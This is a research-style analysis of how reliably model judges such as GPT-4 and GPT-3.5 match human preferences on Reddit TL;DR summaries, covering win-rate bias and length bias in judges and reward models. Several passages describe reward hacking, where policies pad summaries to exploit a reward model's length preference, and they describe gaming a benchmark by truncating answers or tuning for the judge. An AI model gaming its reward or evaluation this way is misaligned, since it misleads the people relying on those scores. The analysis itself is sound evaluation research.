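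The 2020 labels are also a limited test of today's judges. About 43% of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their final reward models included a reference summary, which is useful because the volunteers in the DPO study never judged any. But none included a summary from the final human-feedback policies, and many came from early SFT models. A judge that agrees with people on these older summaries may agree less on summaries from stronger policies, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The labels have also been public for years, so a newer judge could have seen them in training.

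A judge with poor agreement can still be useful for training. Lee and colleagues used the extra-small PaLM 2, which agreed with people 62.7% of the time, to label comparisons for a reward model. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. With labels from the large version, the figure was 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scattered errors can partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that consistently favor one kind of summary don't, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

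### The missing human check for GPT-3.5

Huang and colleagues reported no direct comparison between GPT-3.5 and human raters, even though their win rates depend on GPT-3.5. They did compare its choices with those of their reward models, which were trained on the 2020 labels. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time, the 2.8B model 72.6%, and the 6.9B model 76.7%.

These figures are a poor substitute for a human check. GPT-3.5 served as an outside standard for testing whether the reward models had overfitted their training data. The 40% agreement is also strange, because a reward model that had learned nothing should agree with GPT-3.5 about half the time, and this one predicted the labelers' choices with 63% accuracy. Huang and colleagues concluded that the 1B model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. That would count against using GPT-3.5 as a judge, since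 the reward model learned its preferences from people.

We can work out how little the figures pin down if we assume that all the rates come from the same pairs:

- The 6.9B reward model matched the labelers on 69% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 77%. These sets must overlap on at least 46% of the pairs, so GPT-3.5 agreed with the labelers at least that often.
- The 1B reward model matched the labelers on 63% of pairs but GPT-3.5 on only 40%. On at least 23% of the pairs it sided with the labelers against GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 agreed with the labelers at most 77% of the time.

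A range of 46% to 77% includes both a judge worse than a coin toss and one as good as a trained labeler.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether training could use comparisons between responses to different prompts. The researchers collected judgments from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test. The pairs came from the training split of the 2020 TL;DR data and from a set of chatbot conversations. Two workers judged each pair and could call it a tie. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference flipped.

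| Comparison | People with each other | GPT-3.5 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries of the same Reddit post | 69% | 63% |
| Summaries of two different Reddit posts | 62% | 60% |
| Two replies in the same conversation | 70.1% | 72% |
| Replies in two different conversations | 68.8% | 71% |

On average, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (67.5%), and Bansal and colleagues considered this acceptable. But on the relevant task here, choosing between summaries of the same post, its agreement rate was six points lower than the rate between people. On conversations its rate was slightly higher, so testing it only on chatbot replies wouldn't have revealed the problem.

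The shortfall is suggestive but not conclusive. The human judgments covered 2,000 comparisons. If the researchers divided them evenly among the four rows, each rate rests on about 500 pairs, and the six-point gap is about two standard errors. Ties could also explain part of the shortfall, because a tie can count as a disagreement even when the judge has no consistent preference for the wrong summary. GPT-3.5 was also prompted to choose the more accurate, coherent and harmless response, which differs from the criteria Huang and colleagues used. Still, this result is the best available estimate of how often their judge agrees with people, and it is less favorable than the figures for GPT-4. The same concern applies to the GPT-3.5 win rates that Choi and colleagues reported for MPO.

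### Newer judges and other summaries

A stronger model should usually be a better judge, as the three sizes of PaLM 2 suggest, but agreement also depends heavily on the dataset. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 judges with downloadable weights on eight sets of human-labeled comparisons, none of them made up of Reddit summaries. Even after they averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges' mean agreement with the labels ranged from 81.5% on an easy set to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. An agreement rate from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how often the same judge would agree with people on another.

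Agreement can also differ between aspects of the same summary. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one human annotator at a time and testing whether a model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. The test gives the model some leeway because a model is cheaper than a human annotator. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that three annotators scored on four qualities, GPT-4o passed against all three annotators for coherence but against none for factual consistency, fluency or relevance.

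The choice of measure can also change how well a judge appears to do. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the annotators' more strongly for consistency (0.62) than for coherence (0.47), yet GPT-4o failed the comparison with a human annotator on consistency. The TL;DR studies measured only overall preference, so a judge could reach 70% agreement while missing the factual errors that OpenAI trained its labelers to catch.

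## How can a judge with good agreement report the wrong win rate?

An agreement rate counts a judge's mistakes, but a win rate also depends on which policy the mistakes favor. In the volunteer study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on the comparisons between DPO and PPO 70% of the time under the simple prompt (S) and 67% under the concise prompt (C). Yet GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 11 percentage points below the volunteers' figure under S and only 4 points off under C.

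### From single mistakes to an average

Suppose people prefer the policy's summary in a share $h$ of comparisons. When they do, the judge also picks the policy's summary with probability $s$. When people prefer the opponent's summary, the judge picks the opponent's with probability $t$. The judge can then give the policy a win in two ways. It can agree with people that the policy won, which happens in a share $sh$ of all comparisons, or it can turn a loss into a win, which happens in a share $(1-t)(1-h)$. The judge's win rate is the sum:

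$$j = sh + (1-t)(1-h)$$

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests, and call $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that it also holds for judges that choose between two outputs. Rearranging it separates two effects:

$$j - \tfrac12 = (s+t-1)\left(h-\tfrac12\right) + \frac{s-t}{2}$$

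If the judge is equally reliable in both directions, $s = t$ and the last term disappears. The judge then pulls every win rate toward 50%, but it still picks the right winner if it does better than chance. If $s$ and $t$ differ, the last term shifts the win rate up or down regardless of human preferences.

OpenAI's labelers gave the 1.3B policy a 61% win rate against the reference summaries. Here is what three hypothetical judges would report for the same policy:

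| $s$ | $t$ | Agreement with people | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 55.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 77% | 65.5% |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 73% | 45.5% |

The judge in the bottom row agrees with people as often as OpenAI's trained labelers agreed with each other, but it reports that the policy loses to the references.

The error in the win rate, $j - h$, is the share of comparisons in which the judge turned a loss into a win minus the share in which it turned a win into a loss. These shares add up to the disagreement rate, so a judge with 70% agreement could be off by anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) calls a one-sided error pattern favoritism and illustrates it with 300 comparisons that people rated as 100 wins, 100 ties and 100 losses. An automatic metric that records ten of the losses as wins makes the first system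 look 20 wins ahead. A metric with 20 errors, ten in each direction, would still show the systems as equal.

Even with fixed $s$ and $t$, the error depends on how often the policy really wins. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$. It overstates win rates below 75%, understates those above 75%, and is right at 75%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel. An accurate win rate in one test may therefore mean only that the true win rate was close to the value where the judge's mistakes cancel.

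### The win rates in the DPO study

In the volunteer study, every policy faced PPO at temperature 0, and these were its win rates:

| Policy | Volunteers | GPT-4, prompt S | GPT-4, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

The volunteers put DPO ahead of PPO, as GPT-4 did under C but not under S.

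All six of GPT-4's figures are lower than the volunteers', so its mistakes favored PPO at temperature 0 under both prompts. This is clearest in the SFT matchup, where people preferred PPO's summaries 57% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 68% of the time under C and 73% under S. A judge equally likely to err in either direction would have moved the figure toward 50%, but GPT-4 moved it further away. It picked the right winner but overstated PPO's lead over the SFT model, which was 14 points among people, 36 under C and 46 under S.

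An exaggerated lead is harder to notice than a reversed one because the ranking still looks right. Von Däniken and colleagues found a similar case in machine translation, where people preferred one system's output to another's by 5.5 points, but the automatic metric COMET-22 put the margin at 15.3 points.

### Recovering the two error rates

Rafailov and colleagues published win rates and agreement rates but not $s$ and $t$. We can work them out. Let $a$ be the agreement rate and $x$ the share of comparisons in which people and the judge both choose the policy. They both choose the opponent in a share $1 - h - j + x$, and the two shares must add up to $a$. Therefore

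$$x = \frac{a + h + j - 1}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{x}{h}, \qquad t = \frac{1-h-j+x}{1-h}$$

For DPO under prompt C, $x = (0.67 + 0.58 + 0.54 - 1)/2 = 0.395$, which gives $s = 0.395/0.58 \approx 0.68$ and $t = 0.275/0.42 \approx 0.65$. The same steps give the rest of this table. Its middle columns show the share of all judgments in which GPT-4 and a volunteer disagreed in each direction.

| Policy and prompt | Only the volunteer chose the policy | Only GPT-4 chose the policy | $s$ | $t$ |
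|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, S | 20.5% | 9.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| DPO, C | 18.5% | 14.5% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SFT model, S | 19.5% | 3.5% | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| SFT model, C | 16% | 5% | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| PPO at temperature 1, S | 9% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| PPO at temperature 1, C | 10% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.94 |

Some of these values are rough. The volunteers chose PPO at temperature 1 in only about 34 judgments, so its $s$ has a standard error of at least 8 points, not counting any error from rounding in the published percentages.

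In the DPO rows, prompt S led to fewer disagreements than prompt C, but more than two thirds of them went against DPO. The disagreements under C were nearly balanced, so most of them canceled out in the average.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J, $s + t - 1$, because a judge with high overall accuracy can still distort the rates it estimates. The judge shrinks a real difference to J times its size, so a higher J is better. But J doesn't include the shift, $(s-t)/2$. On the DPO pairs, J is 0.42 for S and 0.34 for C, so choosing by J would favor S, which gives the worse estimate of the win rate. J is more useful for comparing several policies when $s$ and $t$ are the same for all of them, because the shift then cancels out.

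### When the error rates change with the matchup

GPT-4's error rates differed between policies. Under prompt C, $t$ was 0.65 for DPO and 0.91 for the SFT model, a gap of more than four standard errors if we treat the judgments as independent. If the DPO values had also applied to the SFT matchup, GPT-4 would have given the SFT model a 49% win rate instead of the actual 32%.

Part of the change comes from the summary pairs and the human raters, so a low $s$ isn't entirely due to the judge. When one policy usually writes the worse summary, a vote for it is more likely to reflect a close call or a mistake, so another rater is less likely to agree. In the same calculation for two volunteers, the second agreed about 70% of the time when the first chose DPO, but only about 62% of the time when the first chose PPO at temperature 1.

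However, two volunteers drawn from the same pool have the same expected win rate, so their disagreements cancel over many pairs. Replacing a volunteer with GPT-4, by contrast, systematically favored one policy.

GPT-4 wasn't told which policy wrote which summary. It presumably responded to features of the text that were more common in PPO's summaries, and the size of that advantage depended on the summaries they were compared with. GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries, so this is unlikely to be a case of a judge distorting the comparison by favoring its own outputs, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) warn about in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

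Other judges show the same instability. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. In comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, the judge's $s$ was about 0.70 for both, but its $t$ was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.44 for Qwen. Each pair of values came from only about 50 votes, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

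The effect on the win rates was clearer. Chen and colleagues computed 90% confidence intervals from raw judge verdicts on 1,000 random subsets of the data. For the Qwen comparison, none of the intervals from GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.2 contained the human win rate. The judges' bias was plainly larger than the sampling error the intervals allowed for, although the subsets overlapped heavily and so were not 1,000 independent tests. In machine translation, *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) likewise estimates how much a metric misjudges each system, and finds that the error differs systematically between systems.

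Changing error rates cause trouble for any paper that ranks policies by their win rates against the same opponent. Suppose two policies have human win rates $h_1$ and $h_2$ against the references. If $s$ and $t$ are the same for both, the judge reports a gap of

$$j_1 - j_2 = (s+t-1)(h_1-h_2)$$

If $s$ and $t$ are the same for both policies, the measured gap is too small, but the better policy still comes out ahead. If either differs between the policies, the worse one can come out ahead. In the main results of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 gave DPO a 61% win rate against the references and PPO 57%. A $t$ 10 points lower for DPO than for PPO could produce that 4-point gap by itself. In the volunteer study, $t$ varied by almost 30 points across three matchups under the same prompt. The matchups against the references may well have been more alike than those three, but no human judgments exist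 to show it.

Fiedler documents a reversal of this kind. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and a third model, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong. By the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. By Mistral Large's marks, Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s + t - 1 = 0.09$), but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Mistral Large was marking answers, not choosing between summaries, but the same error can occur in papers that compare two policies through their separate scores.

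A judge can also rank several models in the wrong order. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on older Chatbot Arena data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates did not reproduce the full human ranking in any of 100 random splits of the data, and on average they put one of the 15 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, they reproduced the full ranking in 86 splits, so raw win rates can be good enough when the judge suits the task and the gaps between systems are wide.

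### How firm is the DPO reversal?

Sampling error could explain part of the difference between the volunteers' 58% and GPT-4's 47% under S. Treating the 272 judgments as independent gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 points. That is a minimum, because two volunteers judged most of the DPO pairs, and two opinions about the same pair of summaries carry less information than opinions about two different pairs. If GPT-4 gave one verdict per pair, its 47% is based on only about 150 verdicts and has a standard error of about 4 points.

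With errors of that size, 47% is not clearly below 50%. On a new set of posts, GPT-4 might have put DPO slightly ahead even under S. The evidence that the volunteers preferred DPO is stronger. Their 58% is about two and a half standard errors above 50% after allowing for repeated pairs. But perhaps only eleven people judged this matchup, and the calculation leaves out the added uncertainty from their shared tastes.

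Comparing GPT-4 and the volunteers on the same judgments is more informative. Under S, they disagreed on about 82 of the 272. The volunteer chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO in about 56 of those, and the reverse happened in about 26. If GPT-4 favored neither method more than the volunteers did, we would expect about 41 in each direction. The imbalance is 3.3 standard errors, and still more than two if we halve the counts to allow for repeated pairs.

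There is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 under S was less favorable to DPO than the volunteers were, but only weak evidence that it preferred PPO. Under C, the counts were about 50 and 39, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The SFT matchup is a bigger concern for prompt C. About 20 judgments went against the SFT model and only 6 in its favor, an imbalance of roughly 2.7 standard errors, and there were no repeated pairs to adjust for. The human judgments probably came from only five volunteers, whose tastes could explain some of the imbalance. Still, prompt C appears to have remained biased toward PPO in the matchup that tests whether learning from human preferences beats imitation.

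More comparisons would reduce the sampling error but not the judge's bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They took 23 pairs of systems whose human win rate was at least 10 points from 50% and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts. With 25 verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably named the system that humans preferred on 22 of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 did not reliably name it at any sample size on 8 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna did not on 16.

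Agreement on single comparisons was a poor guide to these results. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was only 0.27 for Haiku and 0.30 for Flash-Lite, not much higher than the 0.20 for Opus. The two smaller models often disagreed with individual voters, but their disagreements mostly canceled out. Han and Kim caution that this makes the models' preferences closer to those of Arena voters, not necessarily more correct. Each comparison had only one vote, so some disagreements may reflect an unusual voter rather than a mistaken judge.

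### Choosing the prompt after seeing the human results

Rafailov and colleagues used prompt C for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the volunteers'. Averaged over the three matchups, GPT-4's win rate differed from theirs by about 10 points under S and 7 under C. Agreement rates averaged 78% under S and 77% under C, too close to decide between the prompts.

Selecting the prompt on win rates instead of agreement was sensible because the main results are win rates. Prompt C also made DPO, the paper's own method, look better, but DPO's win rate was even higher with the volunteers than with C, so the change moved GPT-4 toward human opinion.

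However, the volunteer data can't also serve as an independent test of C. A prompt chosen because it fits one set of judgments will usually fit new ones a little less well, since some of the apparent improvement is luck. If S had matched the volunteers more closely, the paper would presumably have used S and cited the same volunteers as support.

With only two candidate prompts, picking one probably involves little luck. We can check this roughly by leaving out one matchup at a time and choosing the prompt with the smaller average error on the other two. C wins every time, so the choice doesn't depend on any single matchup. But this doesn't test the wording of C, which the authors wrote after noticing that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The three matchups also share an opponent, PPO at temperature 0, so a prompt could do well on all of them by leading GPT-4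 to penalize the particular traits of PPO's summaries a little more.

The volunteers answered the question in prompt S, yet GPT-4 came closer to their answers with prompt C, so the extra words in C must have partly offset GPT-4's bias. How much offset a judge needs depends on the summaries it is judging. C removed most of the error for DPO and about a third of it for the SFT model, but slightly increased it for PPO at temperature 1.

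A stronger test would have used some of the volunteers' judgments to choose the prompt and kept the rest to measure its error, but with 593 judgments spread over three matchups, each part would have been small. New judgments on matchups with the reference summaries, which the volunteers never saw, would have been more useful.

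## Do judges reward longer summaries more than people do?

The concise prompt, C, was meant to reduce GPT-4's preference for longer and more repetitive summaries. But human labelers also preferred longer summaries, within the task's length limit. Stiennon and colleagues give this as the reason the human-feedback policies in 2020 learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit authors had.

The labelers had good reasons to prefer longer summaries. A 45-token summary can include details that a 30-token one leaves out, and their instructions ranked essence first and concision fifth. For news articles, labelers scored the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary at 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so length accounts for roughly 80% of their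 lead.

Length bias is only the part of a judge's preference for longer summaries that exceeds people's own, so a judge that favors longer summaries is not necessarily making a mistake.

### The length adjustment in 2020

To estimate what would happen at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It had two inputs: which policies wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

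$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a labeler chooses the summary from policy A over the one from policy B, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how well each policy does apart from length, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the labelers' preference for length. If the two summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the last term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is what remains:

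$$p = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Controlling for length lowered the human-feedback policies' win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 points, which left the 6.7B policy near 65%. The drop from 70% to 65% means that extra length had multiplied the policy's odds of winning by about 1.26. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the human-feedback and supervised policies at 6.7B.

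The regression assumes that a given length ratio helps every policy equally. A plot of win rates at different summary lengths serves as a check, and it shows the 6.7B human-feedback policy beating both the SFT model and the references at every length plotted.

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries about 70% of the time. The 65% figure estimates how often they would have preferred them if the summaries had been of equal length. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right trade-off between coverage and brevity is partly arbitrary, so 65% should not be read as the true win rate or 70% as an inflated one.

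### How length bias can imitate a scaling trend

Suppose a judge and the labelers agree about everything except how much length counts. Call their length coefficients $\gamma_J$ and $\gamma_H$. If people prefer a policy's summaries at rate $h$, the judge reports a win rate $j$ given by

$$\log\frac{j}{1-j} = \log\frac{h}{1-h} + (\gamma_J - \gamma_H)\log\frac{\ell_{\text{policy}}}{\ell_{\text{ref}}}$$

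The excess length coefficient, $\gamma_J - \gamma_H$, is the only part of the judge's preference for length that distorts the win rate. When it equals 1, the judge's odds equal the human odds multiplied by the length ratio.

Now imagine policies of three sizes that people like equally well, each winning 60% of comparisons with the references. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Larger policies write longer summaries, and the judge has an excess coefficient of 1:

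| Policy | Length relative to references | Human win rate | Judge's odds | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Medium | 1.2 | 60% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Large | 1.4 | 60% | 2.1 | 68% |

The judge's scores rise smoothly with model size, though people see no improvement. This can happen only if summary length also grows with model size. If all three policies wrote summaries 1.2 times as long as the references, the judge's score would be 64% for each, which is too high but the same at every model size.

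### GPT-4 and the reward models

GPT-4's preference for longer summaries under the simple prompt (S) is the most direct evidence about a model judge on this task. But we can't estimate the excess coefficient from the volunteers' win rates, because they don't separate the effect of length from that of repetition or other traits of the text.

For the 2020 reward models, there is a cleaner test. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and then other labelers and the reward models compared each edited version with the original. Some edits added words and others removed them:

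| Effect of the edit | Labelers preferred it | 1.3B reward model preferred it | 6.7B reward model preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |

Labelers were 12 points less likely to prefer an improvement that shortened the summary. Perhaps those edits were smaller improvements, or perhaps people like length for its own sake. For both reward models the difference was 23 points, so about half of their apparent preference for length matched people's and the other half was bias. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the 6.7B model on shortening edits, 62.6% against 76.4% for people.)

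The larger reward model was no less biased on this test, and it did worse on an artificial one that compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The 1.3B model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so only 58% of the time.

The bias was smaller on ordinary pairs from a single policy. Labelers chose the longer of two summaries from the 6.7B SFT model 57% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model chose it 60% of the time. The figures were 56% and 60% for pairs from the 6.7B human-feedback policy, and both were 54% for pairs from the 1.3B SFT model.

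A few points of length bias can have a larger effect in a reward model than in a judge, because PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The policy can do this by adding words that labelers wouldn't have rewarded. If the judge in the final evaluation shares the reward model's bias, the padded summaries win there too, and the results don't reveal the problem.

### Length in the Pythia replication

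Huang and colleagues noticed that their PPO policies generally wrote longer summaries than their SFT models. They grouped the comparisons by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's and calculated the win rate in each group, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. PPO beat the SFT model at every length ratio, so its advantage can't come only from writing more.

PPO's win rate rose with the length ratio. Huang and colleagues suggested that either GPT-3.5 prefers longer summaries or longer summaries match human preferences better. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody collected human choices on the same pairs.

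The references could also be partly responsible. A high ratio can mean that the policy wrote a lot or that the Reddit author wrote very little. The shortest references probably omit more of the story, so people might choose the policy's summary more often at high ratios even if they didn't care about its length.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening, in which PPO divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation to keep their scale steady. Whitening led to shorter summaries and lower win rates, but the two versions performed similarly when compared at the same length, so length accounted for most of the drop in win rate. If people value what the extra words add, whitening made the summaries worse. But if GPT-3.5 was just rewarding length, turning whitening off to raise the win rate would have meant tuning the policy to suit the judge. GPT-3.5's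 prompt put less weight on brevity than C did, which might have made it more likely to reward length.

This replication at least capped summaries at 53 tokens as Pythia's tokenizer counts them, which is about the same limit as OpenAI's 48.

### When DPO writes too much

DPO policies have often gone well past that limit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report that the human comparisons these policies learn from favor length only slightly, with chosen summaries averaging 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Yet ordinary DPO produced outputs about twice as long on average. The outputs were longest when $\beta$, the setting that holds the policy close to the SFT model, was small.

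Park and colleagues changed DPO's loss so that length accounts for part of each human choice. For a chosen summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO normally calculates how much more the new policy favors $y_w$ than the SFT model did, and trains that margin upward. The modified version adds

$$\alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

to the margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the chosen summary is longer, the added term already explains some of the preference, and the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen summary is shorter, the policy learns more. This resembles the 2020 regression, except that it controls for length during training and the researchers set $\alpha$ themselves.

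They trained Pythia policies with 2.8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare 256 summaries from each with the human-preferred summaries in the dataset. At the same $\beta$, the length term made summaries much shorter and caused a small, statistically insignificant drop in win rate. More tellingly, a regularized policy with a small $\beta$ wrote summaries about as long as those from an ordinary DPO policy with a large $\beta$, but its win rate under GPT-4 was close to 15% higher. A preference for length can't readily explain that improvement.

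Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, traced some of the excess length to the way DPO adds up its reward over tokens. A long chosen summary contributes more terms to the sum than a short rejected one, which can inflate the margin. Their method, SamPO, samples an equal number of tokens from both. They compared nine variants of DPO, again with a 2.8B Pythia model, and had GPT-4 judge each against the SFT model on 256 posts:

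| Training method | Average tokens | GPT-4 win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 31.9 | 33.3% |
| DPO combined with SFT | 41.4 | 45.7% |
| BCO | 42.9 | 50.6% |
| TDPO | 45.6 | 47.8% |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 47.3 | 58.1% |
| Iterative SamPO | 49.5 | 73.6% |
| DPO | 53.8 | 61.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 66.7 | 73.6% |
| SamPO | 69.5 | 65.7% |

Length and win rate rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Some of this correlation surely reflects quality. Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's very short summaries were sometimes ungrammatical, and people would presumably mark those down too. Iterative SamPO is an exception, since it matched iterative DPO's win rate with about 17 fewer tokens per summary. SamPO itself wrote the longest summaries on this task, although its purpose was to reduce verbosity.

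If these are Pythia tokens, the three longest average lengths exceed the limit that Huang and colleagues enforced. OpenAI's labelers never had to decide whether 20 tokens past the limit were worth reading, so we can't use the 2020 length coefficient to predict how people would judge these summaries. The S and C prompts don't mention a limit, so GPT-4 could reward a policy for ignoring that part of the task.

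### How large is the excess in newer judges?

Separating length bias from a reasonable preference for content requires people and models to judge the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared people with twelve model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Most responses were answers to general requests, and some were summaries of news articles. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and the judges did so in 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer responses more than people did.

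The judges' extra preference for longer responses depended on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response 0.2 percentage points less often than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that longer responses also differ in content, so length might not cause the whole gap. Each pair also had only one annotator's label.

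We can roughly convert the 9.1 points into an excess coefficient. If people chose the longer response about 60% of the time on those pairs, the judges' log odds were about 0.4 higher. Dividing by 0.69, the logarithm of a length ratio of 2, gives a coefficient of at most about 0.6, and lower if many responses were more than twice as long. With a coefficient of 0.5, the judge's figures in the three-policy example would be 60%, 62% and 64%. The coefficient of 1 in that example is therefore a fairly strong bias compared with these judges'. GPT-3.5 could still have had a bias that strong, since it is older and was not among the twelve.

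Controlled edits can show whether a judge rewards added content or just added length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions, and complete answers with truncated ones. Three of the judges favored padding, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly disfavored padding (−0.12) but still chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time, so a judge can evidently favor complete answers without favoring padding.

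Length bias distorts judgments most when the summaries are otherwise close. In *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that evaluate speech, every model preferred the longer response on pairs that people had rated as ties. The models' overall rankings of systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human rankings, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favor particular systems. With TL;DR policies, the bias would probably favor particular systems, since PPO and DPO policies consistently write longer summaries than the SFT models they start from.

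Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. The older DeBERTa model was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 50% when it was concise. An 8B Skywork model was right 71% and 85% of the time in the same two cases. Other Skywork models have served as gold judges for TL;DR policies, and it would be risky to assume that they favor length because the 2020 reward models did. But math solutions are very different from summaries, so the result doesn't establish that those judges favor brevity in summaries of Reddit posts either.

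### Correcting for length without removing quality

The easiest remedy is a prompt that asks for concision, like C, which helped on average in the volunteer study at no extra cost. But no one can know in advance how strongly a judge will respond to such an instruction. One that stops GPT-4 from rewarding repetition could lead another model to penalize useful detail, especially if that model already penalizes padding.

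Comparing policies within groups of summaries of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did, requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it does require enough summaries in every group. The posts in each group can also differ between policies. An SFT model might write long summaries only for complicated posts, while a PPO policy writes them for almost every post. Among long summaries, the SFT model's would then cover harder posts than the PPO policy's.

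A regression uses all the data at once. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied one to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They modeled the judge's probability of preferring model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

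where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $d_x$ represents the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less once an answer is already much longer. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

Length control made the benchmark much harder to game. The baseline GPT-4 model's raw win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. After length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that the judge favored longer answers much more than the voters did.

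A developer could also game length control in the other direction, by truncating a model's bad answers. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and remove them from the final score. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. SimPO's fragmentary summaries could cause the same problem unintentionally, because they are both short and bad.

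A more fundamental objection is that length control removes quality along with bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides a response's quality into desirability, which includes traits such as trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length. In a summary, information mass is close to what OpenAI's labelers called coverage. The 2020 policies improved more on coverage than on any other quality, and setting the length term to zero discards that improvement.

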